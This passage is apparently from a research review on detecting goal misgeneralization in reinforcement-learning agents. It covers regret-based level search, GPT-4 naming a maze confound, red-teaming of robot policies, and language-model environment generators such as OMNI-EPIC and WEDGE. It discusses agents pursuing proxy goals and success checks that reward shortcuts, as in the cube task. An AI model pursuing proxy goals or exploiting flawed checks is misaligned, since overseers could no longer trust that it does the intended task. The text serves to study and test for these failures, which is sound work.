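Better estimates only partly solved the problem of rare levels. When the mazes grew from 13×13 to 17×17 and 21×21, replay and ACCEL fell well behind a trained generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it. Training with this generator took about four times as long.

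### Searching after training

Searching for levels during training changes what the agent learns, but the same search can be used to test a finished agent. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) describes such a test, which looks for levels where a fixed policy has high regret. It divides the possible levels into a grid by their features and searches for a high-regret level in each cell, because a search without the grid could return many near copies of the same failure.

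*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to trained robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. It sorts environments by the policy's internal representation of them and scores each one by how often the robot fails. Failure rate is easier to measure than regret, but unlike regret, it is also high when the task is impossible.

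Most of the search method works as well after training as during it, except the max-latest estimator. An agent that is still learning explores and may find the cheese by accident, but a trained agent that heads straight for the corner may never find it, in which case its estimated regret stays at zero. The tester therefore needs another benchmark, such as a solver or a second agent trained on the level. However, the tester can run the trained agent as often as necessary, because its true regret in a level no longer changes.

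Repeated runs matter because a search selects extreme results, some of which are due to chance. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time in each of 10,000 levels, and the tester runs it ten times in each. In about 130 levels it will succeed six times or fewer, so the worst 1 per cent will look much harder than the rest. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this error in their test of trained agents. They sample 10,000 solvable levels, find the ones where the agent does worst, and run it again in those levels to get the score they report.

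The theoretical guarantee does not apply to testing, because it covers an agent that has trained until no level in the specified space gives it high regret. If a search finds no high-regret levels for a finished agent, the agent may have the intended goal, or the search may have missed the levels that would reveal a different one.

### Letting a language model write the edits

The experiment with different edits suggests that the two approaches could be combined. A language model could write edits that are not on the human-written list, and the search could keep those that produce levels where the agent's regret is high. ACCEL would need few changes, since *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* allows any process that alters levels to serve as the editor.

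Using language models to design environments that reveal wrong goals is still a proposal. The closest existing systems aim to make agents more capable or robust. *LLM-POET* (2024) uses a language model to alter environments within an evolutionary algorithm, and *COvolve* (2026) uses one to write both environments and policies, which compete against each other. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, so it would probably overlook an agent that always pursues a proxy goal. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model in training repeatedly redesigns the generator of its own grid-based tasks based on its performance.

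New edits could also hide information that the agent needs, and the search may then get stuck on levels where regret cannot fall further. Beukman and colleagues propose an algorithm for this problem, ReMiDi, which holds the agent's behaviour fixed in those levels and continues the search in the others.

An exact solver may no longer work after such edits. If a language model added a locked door to Keys and Chests, for example, the solver's answers would be wrong. A script that pursues the intended goal is easier to adapt, and it gives a lower limit:

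regret ≥ return of the script − return of the agent

The script need not be optimal. If the model adds ice that makes the script slip, the limit falls and the search may overlook a revealing level. But if the reward code is correct and the returns are averaged over enough runs, the limit will not exceed zero in a level where the agent already does as well as possible.

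## The maze experiment in which GPT-4 proposed the variation

In the successful ACCEL runs, people had already decided that the edits should move the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, left that decision to a language model. They showed GPT-4 Turbo how a maze agent behaved in training and asked where it might fail. In 80 per cent of queries, its answers identified that the cheese and its location were confounded, meaning that they always occurred together, so the training mazes could not show which one mattered to the agent. The result is early and the model is now old, but this seems to be the only experiment in which a language model proposed the change that exposes a known case of goal misgeneralization.

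### The prompt and the answer

The agent was a mouse like the one in the first maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In training, the cheese lay at a random spot within a region in the upper right corner, and the researchers varied the size of this region from 1 to 10. They paused training after 50 million of 75 million steps and sampled 300 rollouts, which are records of single episodes. The prompt showed each maze as a grid of numbers (1 for a wall, 0 for an open path, 2 for the mouse's starting position and 10 for the cheese), followed by a list of the cells the mouse had visited.

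GPT-4 was told that the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese and that training seemed to work well. It was then asked for settings in which the mouse would fail to reach the cheese although it had succeeded in training. The prompt did not mention the corner.

A sample answer in the paper lists eight possible causes of failure:

1. The maze changes over time, for example because walls move.
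2. The cheese is in a different location.
3. The maze is larger or more complex.
4. The maze has a different structure from those in training.
5. The maze has an irregular shape or open areas.
6. The mouse starts from a different point.
7. The reward structure is different.
8. The maze contains distractors, such as fake cheese.

The second item also includes the possibility that the agent learned to go to a fixed location, which is a general description of the proxy goal. The researchers pursued only this suggestion.

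Only the second of the eight changes separates the cheese from the corner on its own. The others leave the cheese in the corner, and the seventh also changes the reward rule. Trying all eight takes little work in a maze, but it would take much more if each suggestion needed a new simulator or a day of robot trials.

### From GPT-4's preferences to a new reward

Nait El Barj and Sautory wanted a method for cases where the designers cannot change the training environment or do not have a reward function for the new one. They therefore did not use the simplest remedy, which would have been to continue training in mazes with the cheese in other places. Instead, they ran the partly trained agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, without training it there, and collected 158 rollouts. They cut every rollout to 50 steps, and the mouse reached the cheese within that limit in 46 per cent of them.

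The researchers formed 1,800 pairs from these rollouts and asked GPT-4 which rollout in each pair it preferred. Both mazes in a pair had the same dimensions, so that size would not affect the choice. GPT-4 chose the second rollout in 56 per cent of pairs and the first in 43 per cent. To cancel this bias, they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

They then trained a small network, the reward model, to predict GPT-4's preferences. The network assigns a reward to each step, and the probability that GPT-4 prefers rollout 1 to rollout 2 is

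exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

where S₁ and S₂ are the total rewards of the two rollouts. When the reward model predicted a clear preference in the validation pairs, it agreed with GPT-4 at least 95 per cent of the time. But it recovered only just over half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

For the last 25 million steps, the agent returned to its original mazes and trained on the learned reward instead of the original one. A comparison agent trained on the original reward throughout. In the final test, where the cheese could be anywhere, the agent with the learned reward did better than the comparison agent for seven region sizes (2 to 7, and 9) and about as well for the other three. Its gain was largest at size 4. It still earned the maximum reward in the training mazes.

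There was no gain at size 1, because the cheese is then always in the corner and the learned reward could not separate the two goals in the training mazes, however well GPT-4 had judged the rollouts. GPT-4 had suggested mazes that would separate them, but the agent never trained in one. With a larger region, the learned reward may have helped by penalising a corner-seeking mouse's short detours more than the original reward did, and the researchers give a similar explanation. When they used an equal mixture of the learned and original rewards, the advantage disappeared for regions smaller than 4.

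The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper mentions no repeated training runs with different random seeds, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change which goal an agent learns. As with ACE, the final test also used the same kind of change as the method.

Nait El Barj and Sautory also tested how well GPT-4 understood the task. It judged correctly whether a path reached the cheese in 77 per cent of 100 examples, but solved only 10 per cent of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer. The researchers take this as a sign that a language model can supervise an agent at a task it cannot do itself. However, half of the 100 paths reached the cheese, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, and the gap between the two abilities is smaller than it looks. In this maze, a short program could have judged every path correctly by checking whether it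 included the cell marked 10. GPT-4's judgement would be more valuable in tasks that have no such check.

### What the 80 per cent measures

GPT-4's proposal may have come from published work in its training data. Langosco and colleagues first published their maze experiment in May 2021 and credit the idea to a text from 2020. The prompt described the same mouse, maze and cheese.

The answer could also have come from general knowledge about reinforcement learning, since much of the sample would fit almost any maze agent. For example, it warns of trouble if the mouse always starts from the same point, although the rollouts in the prompt included the starting positions, which would show whether the start varied.

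The prompt also assumed that the agent would fail somewhere and asked only how. To find out whether GPT-4 had noticed something specific to these mazes, the researchers could have asked the same question about an agent that had trained with the cheese everywhere. Suppose that location is confounded with the goal in 10 per cent of environments, and that the model names location in 80 per cent of those. How much a tester learns from its answer depends on how often it names location when nothing is wrong:

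| Model names location when it is not confounded | Chance that location is confounded when the model names it |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 10% |
| 20% of the time | 31% |
| 2% of the time | 82% |

In the first row, the answer does not change the tester's estimate. The experiment had no such control, so it cannot show which row applies to GPT-4.

The paper does not give the number of queries either. Eight successes in ten queries would be consistent with a true rate of about 49 to 94 per cent, while 80 successes in 100 would narrow the range to about 71 to 87 per cent.

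Asking more than once might catch some of the misses. If each query misses with a probability of 0.2 and the misses are independent, the probability that five queries all miss is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 0.03 per cent. But if the same blind spot causes every miss, the five queries succeed or fail together, and the probability stays at 20 per cent. Even if a shared blind spot caused only half of the misses, five queries would still all miss about 10 per cent of the time.

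Most queries succeeded in this maze, so asking again after a failure would probably have helped. In another environment, the model might overlook the decisive feature every time, and a success rate from one maze doesn't show how common such environments are.

Asking a different model may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These studies compared different models, not repeated answers from one model, and none asked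 the models to suggest what to vary.

### Naming a known confound and finding an unknown one

A long list has an advantage in a test with a known answer, because nobody has to try the wrong suggestions. A list's usefulness to a tester who does not know the answer depends on how many of its suggestions reveal something about the agent. Nait El Barj and Sautory did not check this for any of GPT-4's lists.

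A study of image recognition shows how one could measure the discovery of unknown confounds. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 image recognition models that each depend on a hidden attribute. For instance, a bird detector might give a lower score when the bird is not on a beach. The attributes fall into 18 types, and some are deliberately unnatural, so general knowledge about common errors is less useful for guessing them. One suit detector, for example, responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit.

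The tester in this study is an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It suggests attributes, generates or edits images to test them, and reaches a conclusion. A separate copy of the language model then describes new images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the two groups' scores do not differ enough, the agent revises its conclusion and experiments again, for up to ten rounds, though most runs took two to four.

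Results improved with these further rounds. The agent also found dependencies in existing models that no one had reported. For example, it found that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

GPT-4 had no chance to test its suggestions in the maze experiment. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) suggests that testing can help. Language models that tried to work out the rule behind an unknown system from observations alone could get stuck on spurious patterns, but choosing their own experiments helped them revise wrong guesses.

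Researchers could build a similar benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents. They might train 50 maze agents, each with a different feature tied to the cheese, and another 50 with no such feature. A language model would get a fixed number of trials with each agent and would have to name the feature, if there is one. The second group would show how often the model names a feature when there is none. Researchers would also need to check each agent's behaviour before counting a success, because an agent may not have learned to pursue the feature that the model correctly names.

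The count should also leave out failures that were already known. *DreamTest* (2026), which predicts the failures of reinforcement-learning agents with a learned model of the environment instead of a language model, says earlier tests inflated their results in two ways. Some used failures recorded during training, which the finished agent might no longer repeat, and some began their searches from known failures and found them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns every case with the final agent and counts only new failures.

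### Later studies of how policies fail

No later study appears to have asked a language model to predict goal misgeneralization. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), which uses a language model to label the relevant variables in Atari games, describes automatic methods for finding and correcting spurious correlations as underexplored. *From Actions to Words* (2025) found that a language model's summaries of trained policies closely matched experts' summaries, but left predicting behaviour in new situations to future work. Several other studies have used language models to look for failures of any kind.

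In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for 10,000 tasks in which an agent would probably fail. The prompt described the agent and its abilities. For comparison, a program spread another 10,000 tasks evenly over the possible settings. The table gives the number of failures by agents without deliberately added defects.

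| Environment | GPT-4o's tasks | Evenly spread tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 4,890 | 483 |
| Three cooperating agents | 137 | 139 |
| Flappy Bird | 7,885 | 1,238 |
| Grid with lava | 8,793 | 6,815 |
| Two-legged walker | 8,101 | 7,880 |

These numbers include tasks that no agent could complete. In the lava grid, a separate planning program showed that all 6,815 failures in the evenly spread tasks were on impossible tasks, so GPT-4o's higher count may mainly reflect more impossible tasks. The Flappy Bird comparison is also doubtful, because another table in the paper gives about 7,990 failures for evenly spread tasks. The tenfold difference in collision avoidance is more promising, since nearly all the evenly spread tasks there were possible, but the paper does not separate possible from impossible tasks for GPT-4o.

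Testing real robots takes time, so predicting their failures in advance is especially useful. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predicted how two policies that control a robot arm would perform under changed conditions. People chose 12 changes, including new lighting, a different table height and a person standing nearby. An image model edited pictures from the robot's cameras to show each change, and a model that handles both images and text selected the most accurate edits. The system compared the policy's internal representation of each edited picture with its representations of ordinary pictures. It predicted a lower success rate when more of the edited pictures had unusual representations.

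In more than 500 trials with the robot, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The system correctly predicted that table height would matter more than a person nearby. For one policy, changing the height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent, while a person close to the table made little difference.

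This method would probably not detect that an agent had learned the wrong goal in CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues found little sign that their agent's internal features contained useful information about the coin. Those features might therefore look ordinary even when the coin is in a new place, and the system would predict success.

Other studies use models that handle images and text to design harder tests for robots. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), such a model chose where to deform objects so that a robot would fail to handle them. Its choices led to severe grasping failures in fewer steps than manual choices. For opening drawers, however, manual choices caused almost complete failure immediately. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a system that writes scenarios with people moving around a warehouse robot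 and revises them after each simulation. The survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers similar work on self-driving cars, including systems that generate scenarios from recorded traffic and crash reports.

*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the most rigorous check of a language model's suggestions. Its system, WEDGE, studies agents that search for objects in simulated homes. WEDGE gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a fixed list of measurements, such as the number of rooms and the shortest-path length, for 15 successful and 15 failed episodes. Gemini proposes features that might explain the failures and writes each one as a short program.

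WEDGE then calculates each feature for all recorded episodes. A feature passes only if the success rate differs by at least 10 percentage points between the third of episodes with the highest values and the third with the lowest. The difference must also hold in episodes not used to set the thresholds, and the feature must add information to those already accepted. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the strongest feature was how much of the target's room has a clear view of the target, with a gap of 28.5 points. For two other agents, it was the share of the route before the target comes into view, with gaps of about 37 points.

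WEDGE builds new homes that are difficult in the same way and uses them to train the agents further or, for one agent, to supply examples for the prompt. After two rounds, the three agents' success rates had risen by 3.3 to 4.1 points, more than with the same number of random or merely difficult examples. *EnvHarness* (2026) applies a similar cycle to language-model agents that write software or do office work. It diagnoses weaknesses from the agents' past attempts, changes the environment to target those weaknesses, and tests the changes with new attempts, keeping the original success check.

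As it stands, WEDGE could not discover that the coin's position matters in CoinRun. It learns from failures, but an agent that runs right succeeds in nearly all ordinary levels. It also rejects any feature that has the same value in every episode, which would exclude the coin's position. Even if someone supplied levels with the coin elsewhere, WEDGE would have the same weakness as selection by learnability, because it keeps only levels in which the agent succeeds two or three times out of five. To look for wrong goals, a system like this would have to take the features that never vary in training and have the language model suggest which to change.

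## Systems that write environments and judge whether they are interesting

WEDGE can vary only features that it can compute from a fixed list of measurements. OMNI-EPIC has far more freedom. Its language models invent a task for a simulated robot, write the task's world and reward function as code, and judge whether the task is interesting enough to train on. OMNI-EPIC could therefore write levels that reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal, but it may not keep them, because its developers wanted the judge to screen out small variations of earlier tasks.

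### Why learning progress was not enough

The judge comes from *OMNI*, in which Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) tried to train agents that never run out of new skills to learn. With an endless supply of tasks, a program has to choose what the agent should practise next. One common method favours tasks with high learning progress, meaning that the agent's success rate has recently changed. For each task, the program keeps a running average of the success rate and a second, slower average, and compares the two:

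learning progress = |p_recent − p_gradual|

Zhang and colleagues adjust both averages to give more weight to tasks at which the agent rarely succeeds. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores zero, so the method avoids tasks that are much too easy or too hard, but it can still select uninteresting ones. For example, an agent could keep making measurable progress by arranging silverware in slightly new ways and never try anything else.

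Earlier researchers tried to define interesting tasks with formulas, such as measures of novelty, but an agent can score well on a formula by producing many results that differ only superficially. Zhang and colleagues instead used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing may have learned some of their taste.

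The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 "boring" tasks that differed from these only in number, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. Given the tasks the agent could already do, GPT-3 predicted which others a person would find interesting. The program then multiplied the sampling weight of the boring tasks by 0.001. The table gives medians over ten training runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time.

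| How the program chose tasks | Learned, out of 105 | Learned, out of the 15 interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3's judgements worked almost as well as those of an oracle the researchers built for comparison. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and their prompt gave GPT-3 examples of interesting choices. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could apply their distinction and the distinction helped the agent learn.

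### One task's path through OMNI-EPIC

In *OMNI*, the judge mostly chose from existing tasks or proposed new ones in a fixed simulated kitchen. Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *OMNI-EPIC* by having language models write the environment too. Their robot, R2D2, runs in the physics simulator PyBullet and can move forwards and backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing.

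The system keeps an archive of tasks, each with a description and its code. The archive begins with three descriptions written by people: cross a bridge with gaps, climb some stairs, and kick a ball into a goal. Later it also holds tasks that the robot tried and failed to learn.

To create a task, the program picks one from the archive at random and retrieves the five learned and five failed tasks most similar to it. It measures similarity by converting each task's description and code into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then gives the retrieved tasks to the language model Claude 3 Opus and prompts it to propose a new task that is learnable and also novel, creative, surprising, or useful to people.

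In one run, the robot had already learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model combined them into a rainbow-coloured bridge whose six segments were separated by 1-metre gaps and rose and fell by a metre every two seconds.

Claude 3 Opus then turns the description into Python code with four main functions:

- *Reset* puts the robot and the objects in their starting positions.
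- *Step* carries out the robot's action and moves the bridge segments.
- *Reward* pays the robot for staying on the bridge or platforms and for getting closer to the end platform.
- *Terminated* ends the episode if the robot falls.

If the code does not run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. Code that runs may still be slightly wrong. For example, the six segments and five gaps of the new bridge add up to 23 metres, but the platforms are only 22 metres apart, so the last segment overlaps the end platform.

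A second judge, GPT-4o, compares the finished task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. This check is useful because the model that proposed the task was given only part of the archive. GPT-4o may accept a task simply because it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful. The system discards rejected tasks and starts again.

Training starts from a copy of the policy for the most similar task that a robot has already learned. For the new bridge, this was the policy for the bridge with moving segments. The robot trains for 2 million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. A separate function in the generated code then checks whether the robot has succeeded. The robot passed, and the bridge entered the archive as a learned task.

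If a robot fails, a language model revises the task, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world. These experiments allowed one revision before the system stored the task as a failure. Failures also influence later proposals. After a robot failed to learn to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not require it to push anything across them.

### Variety and progress

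Faldor and colleagues first ran the system for 200 iterations without training any robots, assuming that a robot would learn every task. The three starting tasks contained no moving objects, but the new ones included moving platforms, levers, a dodgeball arena and a restaurant where the robot has to clear tables. One task requires the robot to lift a ball that is too heavy to push all the way, although according to the prompt the robot cannot pick things up. The run therefore shows that the system can generate varied tasks, but not that a robot could learn all of them.

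They also did five shorter runs with training. In the run they describe in most detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second judge rejected 1. Over 25 tasks and five repetitions, robots that started from earlier policies had a median success rate of 63.2 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent for robots that started each task from scratch.

Several parts of the prompt also seem to matter. Robots learned only five tasks when the program retrieved examples at random instead of by similarity, and seven when it left out the failures. When the prompt did not ask for learnable tasks, they learned none. The paper shows one run for each change, so the differences are only rough estimates.

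For a more systematic comparison, the researchers built two reduced versions of the system, one with no archive and one that had no second judge and did not ask for interesting tasks. To measure diversity, they compressed each task's embedding to two numbers, plotted the result on a 50×50 grid and counted the occupied cells. The full system filled more cells than either reduced version, and the paper reports p < 0.05. But each version ran only three times. If each run counts as one data point, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.1 even when every run of one version fills more cells than every run of the other.

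The measure of progress counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that a robot eventually learns, and that a language model rates as interesting compared with those already solved. Over five runs, the full system again did better than both reduced versions. This measure is somewhat circular because the system selects tasks using the same kind of rating, but the full system also scored higher on an older measure that leaves the rating out.

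These results are good evidence that the archive and the request for interesting tasks produce more variety, but they provide no evidence about which goals the robots learned. OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist agent for each task, and Faldor and colleagues state that they offer no evidence of generalization across tasks.

### Code that checks the wrong thing

The success check is one reason to be cautious about using such tasks as tests. Fifty people read task descriptions, watched videos of the robot and decided whether it had succeeded. Their judgements agreed with the automatic check 72.7 per cent of the time. The researchers had tried checking success with a model that can interpret images, but found it less reliable than code.

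Some of the published code contains clear errors. In one task, the robot should push a cube into a target zone, but the success function measures the distance between the zone and the robot, so the robot can pass by driving into the zone without the cube. In another task, the robot should push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the wall, but the function returns success as soon as the robot touches the wall.

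Such errors could lead a tester to diagnose goal misgeneralization where there is none. In the cube task, the reward function contains the same mistake, so it rewards a robot for leaving the cube behind and driving to the zone. Someone who read only the description would think the robot had learned a proxy goal. Before using a generated environment, a tester could run one script that does the task as described and another that takes an obvious shortcut, and check that only the first passes.

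### When a dull change is the revealing one

Faldor and colleagues use a football example to explain why learning progress is not enough. A robot could practise "kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions" indefinitely, and they regard such tasks as learnable but not meaningful. Their view is reasonable if the aim is a large repertoire of skills, but a small change of position revealed what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue. A robot that has always had the goal in front of it may have learned to kick the ball forwards, and moving the goal to one side would be a good test of this.

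*OMNI*'s definition of boring tasks creates the same problem for changes in number, the kind of change that exposed the wrong goals in Keys and Chests and the monster gridworld. If the 105 learnable Crafter tasks all had the same learning progress, the judge would reduce the probability of choosing a given boring task from 1 in 105 to about 1 in 15,000. Ordinary training in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed revealing levels far more often than that.

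Learning progress, like learnability, would not detect an agent that always runs past the coin. The diversity measure has a similar limitation, because changing one coordinate in a long program hardly alters its embedding. The new level would probably fall into the same cell as the old one and add nothing to the score.

The bridges show how an archive can grow without breaking a correlation. In the published code for all three (the moving bridge, the one with added gaps and the later drawbridge), the end platform is always straight ahead of the robot. The length, gaps and mechanism change, but "go forwards" and "reach the end platform" still require the same behaviour. To separate these goals, a tester could put the end platform on a branch to the left and leave an identical bridge straight ahead that leads nowhere. If the robot can turn but skilfully crosses the bridge straight ahead, it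 has probably learned to go forwards.

A task that is new in every respect can't replace this test, because it usually comes with a new reward function. The robot that learned to cross the bridge would fail at sorting rubbish on a building site regardless of which goal it had learned, because its training never rewarded sorting rubbish.

### What the archive could still offer

The judge is less strict in practice than this argument implies. It rejected just one of the 23 tasks in the run described above, and the archive contains many similar tasks. The long run includes a group of object-fetching tasks in which the setting changes from a field to connected rooms to a building with a ramp, and the time limit changes from three minutes to five. The short run includes two almost identical cube-pushing tasks, but the robot starts at a fixed position in one and a random position in the other.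 Variations that would reveal which goal an agent has learned may therefore be missing mainly because the first model never proposes them.

The judge also evaluates whole tasks, each of which can contain many levels. One football task places the ball up to 2 metres to either side of the centre line, and the goalposts are 1.5 metres from that line. A ball kicked straight ahead misses in a quarter of the levels, so this task already separates "kick it forwards" from "kick it into the goal". The reward function separates them less well, because it gives reward for any forward movement of the ball. A tester should therefore use the success function to compare the two goals.

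Another task has a football goal that slides 2 metres to each side. Running the policy from the first football task there without further training would show whether the robot aims at the goalposts. The tester would need a baseline, since a ball kicked along the centre line at a random moment still scores about 54 per cent of the time. OMNI-EPIC instead trains each policy on the new task before checking for success, which may remove the behaviour a tester would want to see.

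Environments can also vary in colour. Faldor and colleagues point out that a robot trained with certain colours may fail in an otherwise identical environment with different ones. Changing the colours could reveal whether a robot follows colour, like the agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But in the code for the three bridges, both platforms are always the same grey.

Varied training tasks might also prevent an agent from learning some wrong goals, even if the tasks don't include the exact change that would reveal them. The Crafter agents that rarely practised boring tasks still learned more of them than the agents guided by learning progress alone. *RoboGene* (2026) found a related benefit in real robots that learn from demonstrations. The researchers first trained the robots on tasks that a language-model system had generated for diversity, then gave them 50 more demonstrations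 for each of five new tasks. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds, distractors, lighting and instructions, the robots succeeded in 40.2 per cent of trials, compared with 19.0 per cent after initial training on tasks designed by people. The success rates do not show whether the remaining failures came from a wrong goal or a lack of skill.

The most direct remedy is to prompt the judge for two goals that fit the training levels equally well and a change that would separate them, instead of asking whether a task is new and worthwhile. The current judge is given the code of the old and new tasks but not the robot's behaviour. The code may be enough for this purpose, because it shows which positions the reset function never changes. In the bridge tasks, for example, a few lines fix the end platform directly in front of the start. A model could pick out such constants one by one, and running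 two scripted policies could show whether changing them separates the goals. Faldor and colleagues did not test this approach.

The archive could also help a tester look for goals left over from earlier training. OMNI-EPIC trains its policies on one task after another, so they may keep old preferences, as Brown and Young's maze agents did. If the system records which policy each robot started from, a tester could put the target of an earlier task into the new environment and see whether the robot goes to it.

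### Newer ways to judge a task

Later systems have changed what the judge evaluates. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses the judge to test a model instead of training one. One model, the "scientist", proposes tasks for another and refines them in search of interesting or surprising results. Both are language models or similar general-purpose systems, not reinforcement-learning agents, but the idea would suit CoinRun. A judge that evaluates the agent's behavior would have a reason to keep an ordinary-looking level with the coin in the middle if the agent surprisingly ran straight past the coin.

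Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) similarly argue in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* that earlier judges mostly describe the candidate tasks and use too little information about what the current policy does. Their system shows recordings of the agents to a model that can interpret video, and the model recommends the next task from a fixed set. They tested it in battles between a team of agents and computer-controlled opponents in the computer game StarCraft.

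In one battle, the team gained a clear advantage in numbers but then played erratically and lost to a single remaining enemy. Its win rate was zero, which gave a score-based method no basis for continuing. The video model selected the same battle again, and the win rate rose to about 80 per cent. Overall, the system produced better training sequences than score-based methods or a version without video. The same kind of recording would show a CoinRun agent going past the coin, but the model is prompted to look for useful training tasks, not signs of a wrong goal.

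Other researchers have replaced interestingness with an estimate of what a task will be good for. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, by Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), argues that earlier methods ignore how practising one task affects the others. Before training starts, a language model draws a network of tasks and gives each link from one task to another a strength C between 0 and 1. The value of task m for later learning is then

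D(m) = Σ_t w(t) × max_path [κ^length × product of C along the path]

The sum runs over the other unsolved tasks t that m can help with. The weight w(t) is the importance of t, and κ makes longer paths count for less. For example, suppose collecting wood helps with building a table (C = 0.9), which helps with making a pickaxe (C = 0.8). If κ is 0.9 and both later tasks have importance 1, collecting wood gets 0.81 for the table and about 0.58 for the pickaxe, or 1.39 in total. The program prioritizes tasks that have high learning progress and are either important themselves or have a high D.

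On 256 goals in Craftax, a game related to Crafter, this helped most when the aim was to learn one particular task. It made substantial progress on some targets where learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. When the aim was to learn all 256 goals, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse learned behaviours.

A level with a moved coin would probably get a low D, because solving it unlocks no new skill. The method also leaves out harmful effects of one task on another, which would include leftover preferences like those Brown and Young found. But the language model also estimates whether training on a task is likely to produce progress, given what the agent can already do, and this estimate could help find wrong goals. If an agent can run, jump and avoid enemies, the model should predict that it can reach a coin on an easy platform.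 If the agent fails anyway, it would be worth examining for a wrong goal.

Some alternatives, such as learnability, do not rely on a language model's judgement. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) reviews several other measures, including compression progress. Compression progress is the number of bits an observer saves by updating its model of the data, counting the bits needed to describe both the model and the details it leaves unexplained. Novelty alone is a poor guide in the long run, because a system that seeks it eventually visits everything equally often and stops learning. Compression progress might favour levels where the coin has been moved if the observer were trying to predict the agent's behaviour. After a few such levels, "it runs right" would be a much shorter description than a list of the coins the agent hit or missed.

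Developers also rarely check whether a language model and people find the same things interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) notes that systems such as *OMNI* and OMNI-EPIC rely on a model's sense of what is interesting without comparing it with people's choices. The paper makes this comparison for mathematics and finds that a language-model judge and features calculated by a program complement each other in matching mathematicians' selections.

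## Other systems in which language models write environments as code

OMNI-EPIC keeps a task if a language model judges it interesting. Other systems also write environments as code but select them by different rules, some of which would be more likely to keep a level that reveals a wrong goal. DiCode, described in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, prefers levels that the agent solves about half the time. The system in *COvolve* keeps the levels in which its current policies do worst. In *AutoEnv*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) generate environments to measure how well language models cope with unfamiliar rules, and they discard any environment that fails a series of checks.

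| | DiCode | COvolve | AutoEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model may change | Layout, starting equipment, strength of monsters, goal of the level | Layout and obstacles, or traffic and pedestrians | Everything, starting from a theme |
| What stays fixed | The game's engine and its rewards, apart from a bonus | The task and the solvability checks | The programming interface |
| Which levels it favours | Those the agent sometimes solves | Solvable ones with the lowest success rate | Those that pass the checks |
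| Held-out test | 1,024 new worlds from the original game | Standard mazes and a second town | New levels of the same environments |

None of the three papers tests whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning has learned a wrong goal.

### DiCode: levels that the agent can sometimes solve

DiCode prepares an agent for Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and descends through underground floors. The game rewards 67 achievements, with 1 point for collecting wood and 8 points for the hardest achievements. To create a level, a language model reads the description of an earlier level and the agent's success rates, describes a new level in words, and then turns this description into a Python program.

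In one of the four hand-written starting levels, the player has to collect coal. The player has a wooden pickaxe and a sword, and hunger, thirst and tiredness grow at half the usual speed. The program places five blocks of coal and three cows 4 to 8 squares away. A later level might remove the pickaxe or add monsters. The model can also change numbers such as the monsters' health, but it cannot rewrite the game's logic, for example to make zombies fly.

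The reward differs slightly from that of the original game. The agent gets no reward for achievements that its starting equipment already implies. When it completes the level's goal, the episode ends and it receives

bonus = max(d, 2R)

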